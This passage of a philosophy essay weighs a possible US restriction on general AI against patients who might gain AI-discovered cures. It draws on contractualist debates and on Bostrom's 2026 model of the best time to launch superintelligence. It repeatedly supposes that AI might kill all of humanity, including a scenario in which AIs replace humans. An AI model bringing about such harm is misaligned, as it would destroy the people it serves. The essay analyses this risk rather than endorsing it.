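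Healthy people might also gain from AI medicine, since most of them will eventually get a serious disease. The calculation leaves this out, and it matters more than any of these variations. If general AI gave the healthy person a 10 percent overall chance of 25 extra years, that would be worth 2.5 years and would cancel the whole benefit of the restriction. With any better chance, the restriction would be bad for both of them, and Frick's argument about Ann would count against it. Whether a healthy person has a complaint against the restriction or against its absence therefore depends on how much they expect to gain from AI medicine.

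Timing matters as well. If the catastrophe would come in ten years rather than now, the healthy person would gain 2 years instead of 2.5. If the restriction were a short pause, some patients would live to see it end. Scanlon doesn't think complaints are only about well-being, let alone length of life. A patient who will otherwise die at 30 could reasonably say that 20 more years would mean more to them than to most people.

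### What Congress happens to know

Rüger attacks the ex ante view with a case about a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, which will crack and leave the people inside with permanent but fairly minor disfigurements. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will say you should spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view now requires you to let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box, although nothing has changed except what you can see.

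The same thing could happen with a restriction. Suppose general AI is certain to produce the cure, barring a catastrophe, but the cure will work only in the one patient in ten who carries a certain gene. Nobody has been tested, so each patient has a *q* of 9 percent, which is below the threshold, and Congress may pass the restriction. Then a laboratory tests them all. The carriers now have a *q* of 90 percent and would lose 17.9 years each, so Congress may no longer pass it. It is hard to believe that a blood test could change whether a law is wrong, since the same patients would have died with or without the test.

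Frick can answer part of this by saying that the law has to be justifiable when Congress passes it, given what Congress could reasonably have found out by then. But he also has to address what happens afterwards. Scanlon worried that ex ante reasoning would permit a rule under which doctors force a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful medical experiments, since the rule might be in everyone's interest before anyone is chosen. According to Suikkanen, Frick responds by requiring that we be able to justify every step to each person at the time we take it. This rules out the experiments, because nobody could justify carrying them out to the people who had been chosen.

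This would make a permanent ban on general AI harder to defend than it would seem from a single vote, because keeping a law in force is also a choice. Congress would have to be able to justify the ban each year to the people who were ill that year, and their complaints would get stronger if it became clearer that general AI could cure them.

### When nobody is certain to be harmed

Ex post contractualists avoid the problem of the blood test because they don't care whether we can tell who the victim will be. In Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's example, 100 laborers are about to start work in a field with an unexploded mine. You could remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia. If you leave it, one laborer is certain to suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each laborer's risk is only 1 percent, so on the ex ante view you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz Moreau thinks you must remove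 it, because we know that somebody will be injured, and that person's complaint counts in full.

No one is certain to be harmed by an AI catastrophe, since it may never happen. If the risk is 10 percent, by far the most likely outcome is that AI kills no one. As we saw, a restriction may not deprive any patient of a cure either. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable if at least one person will almost certainly suffer it. He says contractualists still disagree about how to discount harms below that threshold.

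If we don't discount harms by their probability at all, the healthy person has 50 years at stake and the patient 20, so the restriction wins even if the risk of extinction is one in a billion. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, calls this naïve approach obviously implausible. Reibetanz Moreau instead returns to each person's expected harm when we don't know that anyone will suffer the harm, which gives the same results as the ex ante view.

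Rüger thinks it is arbitrary to switch methods when a harm goes from certain to nearly certain. He proposes finding the strongest complaint in each possible outcome and averaging these complaints, weighting each by the probability of its outcome. Otsuka also discounts a complaint by the chance that somebody will suffer the harm, and he thinks each further death matters as much as the first. In practice this means comparing the expected number of victims.

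These rules give very different answers to the same question. Take the disease from the earlier example, with a 20 percent chance that general AI brings the cure if it kills nobody first. That makes an 18 percent chance of a cure. Assume that each patient who misses it loses 20 years and that the restriction cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent:

| Method | At stake for patients | At stake in a catastrophe | Is the restriction justified? |
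|---|---|---|---|
| Count an uncertain harm in full | 20 years | 50 years | Yes |
| Discount it by each person's own chance | About 1 year | 2.5 years | Yes |
| Discount it by the chance that anyone suffers it | 3.6 years | 2.5 years | No |
| Count the expected number of victims | About 310 deaths | 400 million deaths | Yes |

Only Rüger's rule, in the third row, favors the patients. Rüger's ex post view gives no advantage to identified people, but today's patients are not identified. On Frick's view this weakens their claims, because each of them will probably die of the disease whatever Congress does. On Rüger's view it doesn't matter that we can't tell which patients the cure would have saved. If the cure would have come, somebody has lost 20 years. The two views discount the claims of catastrophe victims equally, because everyone would die in a catastrophe, so the chance that anyone dies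 is the same as the chance that you do.

Rüger would not be troubled that 400 million expected deaths are outweighed by 310, since he is working out what a theory that does not add up people's complaints implies about risk, and he leaves open whether such a theory is plausible. He discusses a similar case, in which you can either save one person's leg or remove a one-in-a-million risk that a million people will all die. Under Otsuka's method, you should protect the million, because one expected death is worse than a lost leg. Rüger says that a strict contractualist should save the leg.

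Steuwer uses almost the same case to argue that the ex post view is unstable. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the Midwest, and the government can stop it in a way that will make Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, lose his leg. It could instead release a gas over California that will probably do nothing but has a one in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians, an average of one death. If one Californian chosen at random were certain to die, ex post contractualists would protect California. The gas is no less deadly on average, so it seems that they should protect California from it too. But each Californian has only a one in 40 million chance of dying from the gas, so the government can justify protecting them over Johnson only by adding up 40 million tiny complaints. If it may do that, the television station may add up the football fans' complaints and leave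 Jones unrescued. So ex post contractualists have to accept the gas, which means they too give less protection to statistical lives, as they criticize Frick for doing.

Extinction caused by AI is like the gas case, but the risk is much larger. That difference matters because a complaint about death, even discounted to 5 percent of its full weight, is far stronger than a complaint about missing a football match.

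Steuwer also objects that ex post views make the answer depend on how many people we consider together. If each of the 1,000 patients lives in a different town, and we leave aside people who fall ill later, the delay has only about a 5 percent chance of killing the patient in any one town. On Rüger's rule, the patients' side then has about 1 year at stake against 2.5, so the restriction is justified. For the whole country, the figures are 3.6 against 2.5, so it isn't. Only the patients' side changes, because the risk of extinction is the same for a town as for a country. Congress could therefore justify the law to every town separately but not to all of them at once, which is very odd.

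### The doomed and the unlucky

Steuwer prefers an ex ante view based on objective chances rather than chances that reflect our ignorance. If a certain Californian has a gene that ensures a dust cloud will kill them, that person has a full-strength complaint, even if nobody can find out who it is. If a truly random process will determine who dies, everyone has a fair chance of surviving, and whoever dies is merely unlucky.

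Steuwer supports the distinction with a story from the Second World War, which the mathematician Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for. Pilots at an air base in the Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them had flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half could have stayed on the ground, and twice as many would have lived. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks it did so because the plan would have doomed half the pilots, whereas each of them had a chance under the existing system.

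On this view, patients with the gene have a full complaint before anyone tests them, and the blood test doesn't change it. This is an improvement on Frick. But how long most patients live depends on how each case develops, so they are unlucky rather than doomed, and their complaints are still discounted.

It is less clear what the view implies about extinction. The way companies are building AI may already have settled whether it will kill us, in which case either everyone is doomed or nobody is. In the dust cloud case, the government knows that somebody has the gene, whereas Congress doesn't know whether AI will kill anybody. Congress would therefore still have to discount the complaint, and the question of how to discount it remains.

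Suikkanen tries to keep the ex post view and add what is right about the ex ante view. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith still has a complaint, because Jones put him in danger. So Suikkanen lets people object both to the harm they suffer and to the risks they have lived with. He also lets one person's objections add up, since this doesn't combine different people's complaints.

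This seems close to what many supporters of a restriction feel about AI companies, whose work they would resent even if nothing went wrong. Suikkanen also points out that contractualists judge general rules, not single decisions. A rule that allowed every technology with a 5 percent risk of extinction would soon become very dangerous, since ten such risks, if independent, add up to a 40 percent chance of disaster. But patients can use the same argument, because a general rule against risky research would lower their chance of a cure for every disease they might get.

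The proposal's weakness is that its conclusions depend entirely on how bad it is to live under a risk. Suikkanen says some version of his view will match whatever we already believe about when to help the larger group. This protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means we can't use it to find out whether a restriction is justified.

He separately argues for rescuing Gareth because people in a community promise, at least implicitly, to help each other in an emergency. Gareth can complain that others broke this promise, but miners who die in later accidents can't. Patients would have a similar complaint if Congress cut off a treatment they were receiving. The complaint is much weaker for a cure that nobody has invented or promised.

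A restriction that harms some patients might be easier to justify if Congress compensated them. Endörfer gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when a piece of an airplane falls on him. He argues that we owe Jeb compensation for the arm, and that ex ante contractualists can explain only why we owe him something for the one-in-a-million risk. If Congress restricted general AI, no one could pay the full amount to the right people, because we would never learn which patients the cure would have saved. No one could compensate the victims of an extinction either, but Congress could do something for all the patients, for example by spending more on narrow AI for medicine and on trials, which would also reduce the harm.

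### Adding up similar complaints

Many philosophers who agree with Scanlon about Jones still think he goes too far in refusing to add up complaints. Most people would save a thousand people from losing both legs rather than save one person from death. *Limited aggregation* is the view that we may add up complaints if they are similar enough in strength to the ones they compete with. Enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of missed football matches can. Rüger suggests we should help a person who has much more at stake than anyone on the other side, and otherwise do whatever has the best results overall.

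The answer then depends heavily on how much the restriction lowers the risk. If it lowers the chance of extinction by five points, a healthy person gains 2.5 years. A patient with a *q* of 30 percent loses 5.9 years, which is more but still comparable, so we may add up the complaints on each side. There are billions of healthy people, so the restriction is easily justified unless they also stand to gain from AI medicine. If it lowers the chance of extinction by only a tenth of a point, each healthy person gains 18 days, and if by one in a million, 26 minutes. Compared with a patient's loss of several years, 26 minutes seems comparable to a missed football match, and no number of people gaining that little would justify the restriction.

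Nobody has convincingly explained how similar two losses must be before one can be weighed against the other. Losing years of life is clearly similar enough to losing other years, and losing minutes clearly is not, but there is no obvious point in between at which the losses of billions of people should suddenly stop mattering. Voters who disagree about whether to restrict AI often disagree about whether the risk is 10 percent or one in a million, so on this view they could accept the same moral theory and reach opposite conclusions.

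Steuwer considers and rejects one way to avoid the problem, which is to treat a complaint about death as serious however unlikely the death is. Suppose you can save only one of two dying people, and to save the first you must call an ambulance, which puts other people on the road at a tiny risk. If every risk of death were serious, that tiny risk alone would require you to let the first person die. That seems wrong, since both dying people have an equal claim to your help.

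### People who may never be born

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the very distant future should be one of our main moral concerns. Its supporters point to the number of people who might live then, which is at least a quadrillion on one estimate (Curran 2025). Contractualists can't use such a number directly, because they don't add up complaints. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran concludes that contractualism is in large part incompatible with longtermism. If we lower the risk of a catastrophe by one in a million, each person in the distant future gains only a one-in-a-million better chance, however many people there are. Judged ex post, we will almost certainly have helped no one. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, makes this argument about efforts to prevent catastrophes.

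*If contractualism, then AMF*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that contractualists should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, before giving to projects that reduce the risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities asks readers to imagine telling a desperately poor person, whose child may die, why the money went elsewhere.

Some readers objected that the argument leads to unacceptable conclusions in other cases. A bed net gives any one child only a small chance of being saved, so they said a strict contractualist ought to neglect malaria as well and spend a billion dollars curing one woman of a rare disease, which would cost each American about three dollars. The post's author accepted that favoring identified people is a real problem for contractualism, but said that every moral theory has serious problems and that the post was only about what follows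 if contractualism is true.

The exchange was about donations, but a law could have a much larger effect. If a donor's project lowered the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, a healthy person with 50 years left would gain less than two days of life expectancy. A restriction that lowered the risk by five percentage points would do 500 times as much. If future people have the same sort of claims as the living, and the reduction lasts, someone due to be born next century would gain 5 percent of an 80-year life, or four years, the same as a newborn today. So for a strict contractualist, future people add nothing to the case for such a restriction, because a living child can already make as strong a complaint as any of them could. On limited aggregation they would add many complaints, but the living are probably numerous enough without them.

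It is also doubtful that people who are never born can complain at all. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) imagines that you must either point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. On average, either choice kills one sixth of a person. Zameska argues that you should destroy the box. If you pulled the trigger and the box was empty, you would have endangered a real person for the sake of nobody, and you could not justify that to them.

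Zameska takes this as a limited defense of favoring identified people, since we can be sure that they exist. This defense gives patients no advantage over healthy people alive today, who also certainly exist and who, on the supporters' view, have AI pointed at them like the revolver. It does favor both groups over people who may never be born. Zameska admits that many will find one consequence of the argument implausible. If the box had a one in six chance of containing a hundred people, the argument would still seem to require you to destroy it. Zameska replies that this comes from contractualists' refusal to add different people's complaints together, and might be a reason to reject contractualism itself.

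People born under a permanent ban who die of diseases that general AI would have cured could complain about the ban, at least if we set aside the non-identity problem. But if AI kills everyone, the people who would have been born afterwards will never exist, so they cannot complain. Oddly, then, the unborn could count against a permanent ban but never in favor of one, even if it prevented human extinction.

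Few people would accept this as the whole truth about extinction, and contractualists don't have to. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what we owe to each other, which leaves room for other reasons to want humanity to survive. Rüger combines people's complaints with an impersonal reason to bring good lives into existence, which can sometimes amount to an obligation. He warns that when the long-term future is at stake, the impersonal reasons may be so strong that individual complaints have little or no role. It would then hardly matter whether Congress could justify its decision to a patient.

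## Does counting expected years of life favour the sick?

Contractualists refuse to add up what different people stand to gain and lose. Someone willing to add could ask which choice gives people the most years of life. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about extinction, asks almost exactly this about superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. In practice he counts everyone now alive. On many of his assumptions, they should want superintelligence soon, even at a high risk that it kills them all.

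Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation may kill the patient, but without it the patient faces a small risk of death every day, and the risks add up. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will die unless somebody learns to stop aging. Bostrom therefore rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since a person who declines to play roulette is safe.

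### Forty years against 1,400

His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose a person's chance of dying is the same every year. Their remaining life expectancy is then 1 divided by that chance, so someone with a 1 in 40 chance can expect 40 more years. Let *m*₀ and *q*₀ be yearly mortality and the quality of a year of life without superintelligence, *m*₁ and *q*₁ the same quantities after a successful launch, and *x* the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately.

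Without a launch, a person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality. With a launch they can expect (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. The launch is better for them if the second number is larger, which means that

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, because the world's median age is a little over 30 and life expectancy at birth is about 73. He also assumes that superintelligence would stop aging and lower everyone's yearly chance of dying to about 0.07 percent, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, life expectancy is about 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent.

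Bostrom calls the 1,400-year estimate conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that he was still giving a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years in November 2026, and describes the estimate as theoretical. The 97 percent figure depends almost entirely on this estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. It would be 67 percent if each year of life also became twice as good.

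### The same gain for a patient and a healthy person

An average hides large differences between people. Suppose AI medicine would add 20 years to anyone's life. Someone with *L* years left would then gain from a launch if the risk were below 20/(*L* + 20). That threshold is 95 percent for a patient with one year left and 25 percent for a healthy young person with 60 years left. At a 50 percent risk, the patient should want superintelligence tomorrow, while the young person should want to wait until it is safer.

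This difference comes from prognosis, not from who is identified. A woman with an undetected tumor that will kill her within a year has as much to gain from an early launch as a diagnosed patient. A healthy child whose name and photograph appear in every newspaper has the same interest in a late launch as any other healthy child.

But the 95 percent assumes that the patient gets the treatment immediately, and a patient with one year left can't wait through clinical trials. Suppose the treatment instead arrives some years after the launch and adds 20 years to the life of anyone still alive to take it. If the patient's chance of dying is the same every month, with an average of one year left, only 5 percent of such patients live three years and fewer than 1 percent live five. The highest risk that each person should accept changes a good deal:

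| When the treatment comes, if AI does not kill everyone | Patient with 1 year left | Healthy person with 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 95% | 25% |
| After 3 years | 50% | 24% |
| After 5 years | 12% | 23% |
| 20 percent chance that it comes, after 3 years | 17% | 6% |
| 20 percent chance that it comes, after 5 years | 3% | 6% |

With a five-year wait, the healthy person should accept more risk than the patient, because the healthy person will probably live to benefit. Counting expected years therefore favours the very sick only if general AI would bring cures fast, and Amodei and Javorsky disagree about whether it would. People with five or ten years left have a stronger interest in an early launch than people who are about to die.

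### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence at any level of risk, and many supporters of a restriction want time to make it safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall as safety research advances. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, it is *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom's equations imply that expected years of life are highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

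(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting any longer costs more than it gains. With 40 years left on average, 1,400 years after success and a starting risk of 50 percent, the results are:

| Fall in risk each year | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
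| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

The falls in risk are proportional, so a 10 percent fall takes the risk from 50 to 45 percent in the first year. The best wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. It is short if research is very fast, because the work finishes early, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

If the risk from a launch falls by 10 percent each year, a patient with two years left should want a launch immediately, while a child with 80 years left should want to wait about 15 years. The patient's chance of dying in any year of waiting is 40 times the child's. Bostrom accepts that old and sick people have different interests from young and healthy people, so no launch date is best for everyone.

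The model has a flaw that matters more for the average person than for the patient. If everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, 2.5 percent of the world's population dies every year. The actual figure is about 0.75 percent (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. If the death rate stayed at today's level, the best wait in the case with a 10 percent yearly fall would be about 20 years instead of 9. Twenty years is too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is between the two.

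### Distant years and large gambles

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom allows for this with a *discount rate*, which reduces the value of each later year by a fixed percentage. At 3 percent, which he treats as a medium rate, 1,400 expected years count as only about 33, and 40 expected years count as 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97 percent to 44 percent.

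Discounting usually lengthens the best wait, because it reduces the value of what a successful launch would bring. But it can shorten the wait if life afterwards would be twice as good, because impatient people want to reach that life sooner. In the case with a 10 percent yearly fall, doubling the quality of life gives a best wait of 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with a 3 percent discount rate.

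People also dislike large gambles. Bostrom says few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He represents this by valuing each additional year less than the one before. His medium setting, taken from research on how people value the length of their lives, raises the number of years to the power of 0.74. In the choice between now and never, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 93 percent, or from 44 to 35 percent with discounting.

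That setting may not make people cautious enough. Without discounting, it implies that someone with 40 years left would refuse Bostrom's coin flip but accept one that offered more than about 102 years on heads. Many people would surely refuse that too. The research he relies on was about health, and most medical decisions involve risks far smaller than an even chance of dying today.

### A short pause near the end

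So far we have assumed that safety research advances at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would go fastest just after companies build a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. After a few months or a year they would have solved the easier problems, and progress would slow.

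Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent when such a system is ready, and six months of work halves it. On Bostrom's assumptions, the average person has a 1.2 percent chance of dying during those six months, so the pause is clearly worth it. Five more years of work that cut the risk only from 10 percent to 9 would not be worth it, because the average person would have a 12 percent chance of dying in that time, or about 4 percent at actual death rates.

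This is why the best plan under many of his settings includes a pause of months or a few years, late in development. Under some of them, the best plan is also to hurry through the earlier stages to reach this productive period sooner. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, researchers keep testing the system, and the best plan is to launch early if it passes and keep working if it fails.

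The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would begin at once and have no fixed end date. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good. It might exempt the military, or move the work to less careful countries. Chips might keep improving and cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ended. The pause might also become permanent. The people who decide when to end it will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they may always prefer to wait a little longer, and by the time they grow old, younger people will have replaced them. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

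Whether a pause now would be early or late depends on how close superintelligence is. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Speaking for himself, he wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep others from stealing their systems. If superintelligence does arrive that soon, a pause today would be close to the late pause that Bostrom recommends.

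According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also thinks the chance of disaster is 50 percent if companies go ahead as fast as they can. A disaster might not kill everyone, but if this one did, 50 percent would be far below Bostrom's 97 percent and well above the 25 percent risk that a healthy young person should accept for 20 extra years of life.

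### Giving extra weight to the worse off

*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that it favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if things go wrong and more to gain if they go well. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

Giving extra weight to the sick may make little difference. Suppose one person in ten has a year left and everyone else has 60, and a successful launch immediately gives everyone 20 more years. If we count every year equally, a launch is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is below 27 percent. If we count the patients' years three times over, the limit rises only to 31 percent, because the patients stand to gain at most 20 years each, while nine times as many people stand to lose 60.

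It is also not obvious who is worse off. Bostrom first considers the number of years a person has left, which makes the old and the dying worst off. Another measure is the number of years a person has already had, which makes children worst off. He thinks this is a mistake, and gives the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of the same genetic condition. There is one dose of a medicine that would let either of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the younger one has a stronger claim to it. He prefers to count the total length of a person's life, which makes the two equally badly off.

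The main challenge to an early launch is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer than that adds little. Most of the 1,400 years would then be worth very little, and an early launch would threaten young people's chance of reaching 70 in order to gain them. Bostrom agrees that anyone who held this view should want to wait significantly longer.

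He rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the pain, loneliness and illness that now come with it. If superintelligence restored the health and energy of youth, there would be no reason for life to stop being valuable at 70. Even now, people over 80 want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients of that age in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

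The study is good evidence that life after 80 is valuable to the people living it, but we can't infer from it whether a government should risk a child's first 70 years to give a 90-year-old another 70. Someone could believe both people would value the years equally and still think it fairer for the child to have them. Bostrom treats this as a separate view, about fair shares, and says little against it.

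The full cup view counts against only some patients. A 40-year-old with one year left would gain 20 valuable years from a cure, and an eight-year-old with leukaemia could gain more than 60. A 75-year-old with the same disease would gain almost nothing of value, except perhaps a better quality of life. On this view, young patients therefore have more reason than anyone else to hope for an early launch.

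### Killing most people to give a few long lives

In the online debate over Bostrom's paper, one critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of the population that superintelligence is expected to kill. If a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and the other 3 percent then lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 3 percent of 1,400, or 42 years per person, which is more than the 40 years they would otherwise have had. Almost everyone would find it monstrous for about 8 billion people to die so that 250 million could live for more than a millennium.

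The critic then argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse than the massacre. If 97 percent of people die for certain, the survivors can have children and rebuild, but a 97 percent chance that everyone dies will probably leave nobody to do so. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should therefore prefer the massacre, which is itself obviously unacceptable.

Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, so he went on to more complicated models. He also said that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that the killing would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others. Some people object to unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance at the start.

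This is a fair defense of the 97 percent figure, but the later models have a milder form of the same problem. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date still carries a 32 percent chance of killing everyone. The average is high because 1,400 years for each survivor outweigh the 40 lost by each of the dead, and we can't judge whether that exchange is acceptable by summing years.

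### Children, future generations and consent

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI, criticizes the paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey defense, which means encouraging people to accept a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a view Bostrom doesn't necessarily hold.

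In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated truth, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what a view implies before deciding how much to believe it. He had planned to analyze the interests of future generations too, but left that for later work, which he says he may never do.

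Häggström replies in advance that a thinker is responsible for what he chooses to study first, especially if there may be no chance to study the rest later. That is a reasonable complaint about how policymakers might use the paper, but it isn't an objection to the calculations, whose correctness doesn't depend on who studies the rest.

Another objection is that existing people care about more than how long they live. They want their children and grandchildren to have good lives, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandson's sake while he might want an earlier one for hers. These concerns may not cancel out, since many grandmothers would give up their own last ten years to protect a child from a 10 percent risk of death, and few would want the child to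 run that risk for them.

Concern for people not yet born doesn't cancel out in this way, because they can't wish for an earlier launch on anyone's behalf. One reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations, and the results changed greatly. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 9 years to almost 20, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to 6. Bostrom answered critics of this kind by pointing out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but few governments would say they are indifferent to human extinction.

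Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these gambles. He expects that most people, asked what risk of extinction in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He is 58. A man his age with 25 years left should accept a 44 percent risk to gain 20 more, if he cares only about his own expected years. Häggström evidently cares about other things, as does Emma Pierson, who hopes for delays despite her own high risk of cancer.

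He thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A surgeon may operate on a heart patient only if the patient agrees. The comparison with surgery therefore supports letting a patient choose a dangerous operation, but not operating on everyone just because some patients would choose it.

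The paper also doesn't estimate how likely we are to get a treatment for aging without superintelligence, as a critic pointed out. Bostrom admits that if such a treatment arrived, or if we merely became confident that one was coming, it could be best to wait much longer. For instance, if age-related decline were going to slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait might result in no more deaths than a wait of less than 10 years would now. Bostrom replied to the critic that progress in this kind of medicine would be a good way to reduce the harm from waiting, but that it has been slow so far.

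### How many deaths is a pause worth?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues against delay on similar grounds but with simpler numbers. He supposes that there is a 2 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause, or 680 million in all, 8.3 percent of the world's population. If AI medicine could have saved them, the pause exposes each person to an average 8.3 percent chance of death and removes a 1 percent chance. Barnett says even a two-year pause would add more risk than it removed, since about 1.7 percent of people would die in that time.

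Barnett assumes that AI could prevent every death from the first day of the pause, which is far more optimistic than anything Amodei predicts. He also counts deaths instead of years of life, which affects the result. If AI medicine would add 20 years to each life, the 136 million people who die during a two-year pause would lose about 2.7 billion years. A one-point cut in the risk of extinction saves 82 million lives on average. Each of these people would otherwise lose their remaining 40 years plus the extra 20, for a total of 4.9 billion years. By this count, the two-year pause is justified, but the ten-year one still isn't. Barnett's comparison is strongest if AI would give people very long lives, as he expects.

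The people who answered Barnett mostly disagreed with him about how much a pause would achieve. One thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less, spent on safety, could easily halve the risk. Five years of deaths come to about 4 percent of the population, so on Barnett's terms such a pause would be worthwhile if the risk started above 8 percent. If the risk started at Christiano's 50 percent, the pause would cut it by 25 percentage points. Barnett doubts that even a long pause would cut the risk by more than a tiny amount. He also accepts that delay makes sense for people who think extinction very likely, and directs his argument at those who put the risk below about 15 percent.

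One of Barnett's critics guessed that most people would accept a year's delay to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, reasoning that they care more about their children growing up than about defeating old age. Barnett guessed that the chance would have to be closer to 1 percent, citing how much societies spend on medicine and how little on preventing extinction. But medical spending is weak evidence for this, since people can see what a hospital does for them and may have no idea what spending on preventing extinction would achieve.

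### Delays of millions of years

None of these calculations gives any weight to people who will exist only if humanity survives. The results are very different on an *impersonal* view, which counts the value of all possible future lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, a vast collection of galaxies that includes our own, could support at least ten trillion more human lives for each second sooner that we colonize it. Yet on this view, reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades wastes only a minute part of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, and Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

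Barnett's ten-year pause, which cuts the risk by one percentage point, therefore does far more harm than good on his count, but on this one its benefit is at least a million times the harm. Patients hardly affect the result. Even a delay that let everyone now alive die of old age would be worthwhile if it made humanity slightly more likely to survive. Many people find this conclusion as repugnant as the 97 percent figure.

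In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom already wrote that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first, and should care a good deal about speed. His 2026 paper works out that balance in detail, so it is not simply a change of mind.

Barnett also questions whether the impersonal view supports delaying AI at all. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the galaxies empty, but AIs that wiped out humanity might fill them with their own civilization. If their lives were as good as ours, the future would be no worse, although killing everyone alive would still be a terrible wrong. He suspects that people who want to delay AI for the sake of the distant future are really motivated by concern for the human species.

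One respondent said that this was true of them and that they saw nothing wrong with it. Others may doubt that AIs would have experiences at all. If a civilization of AIs had a one in ten chance of being worthless and would otherwise be as good as ours, cutting the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of a million years. Barnett answers that an AI civilization could just as well be much better than ours, and that nobody has good evidence either way.
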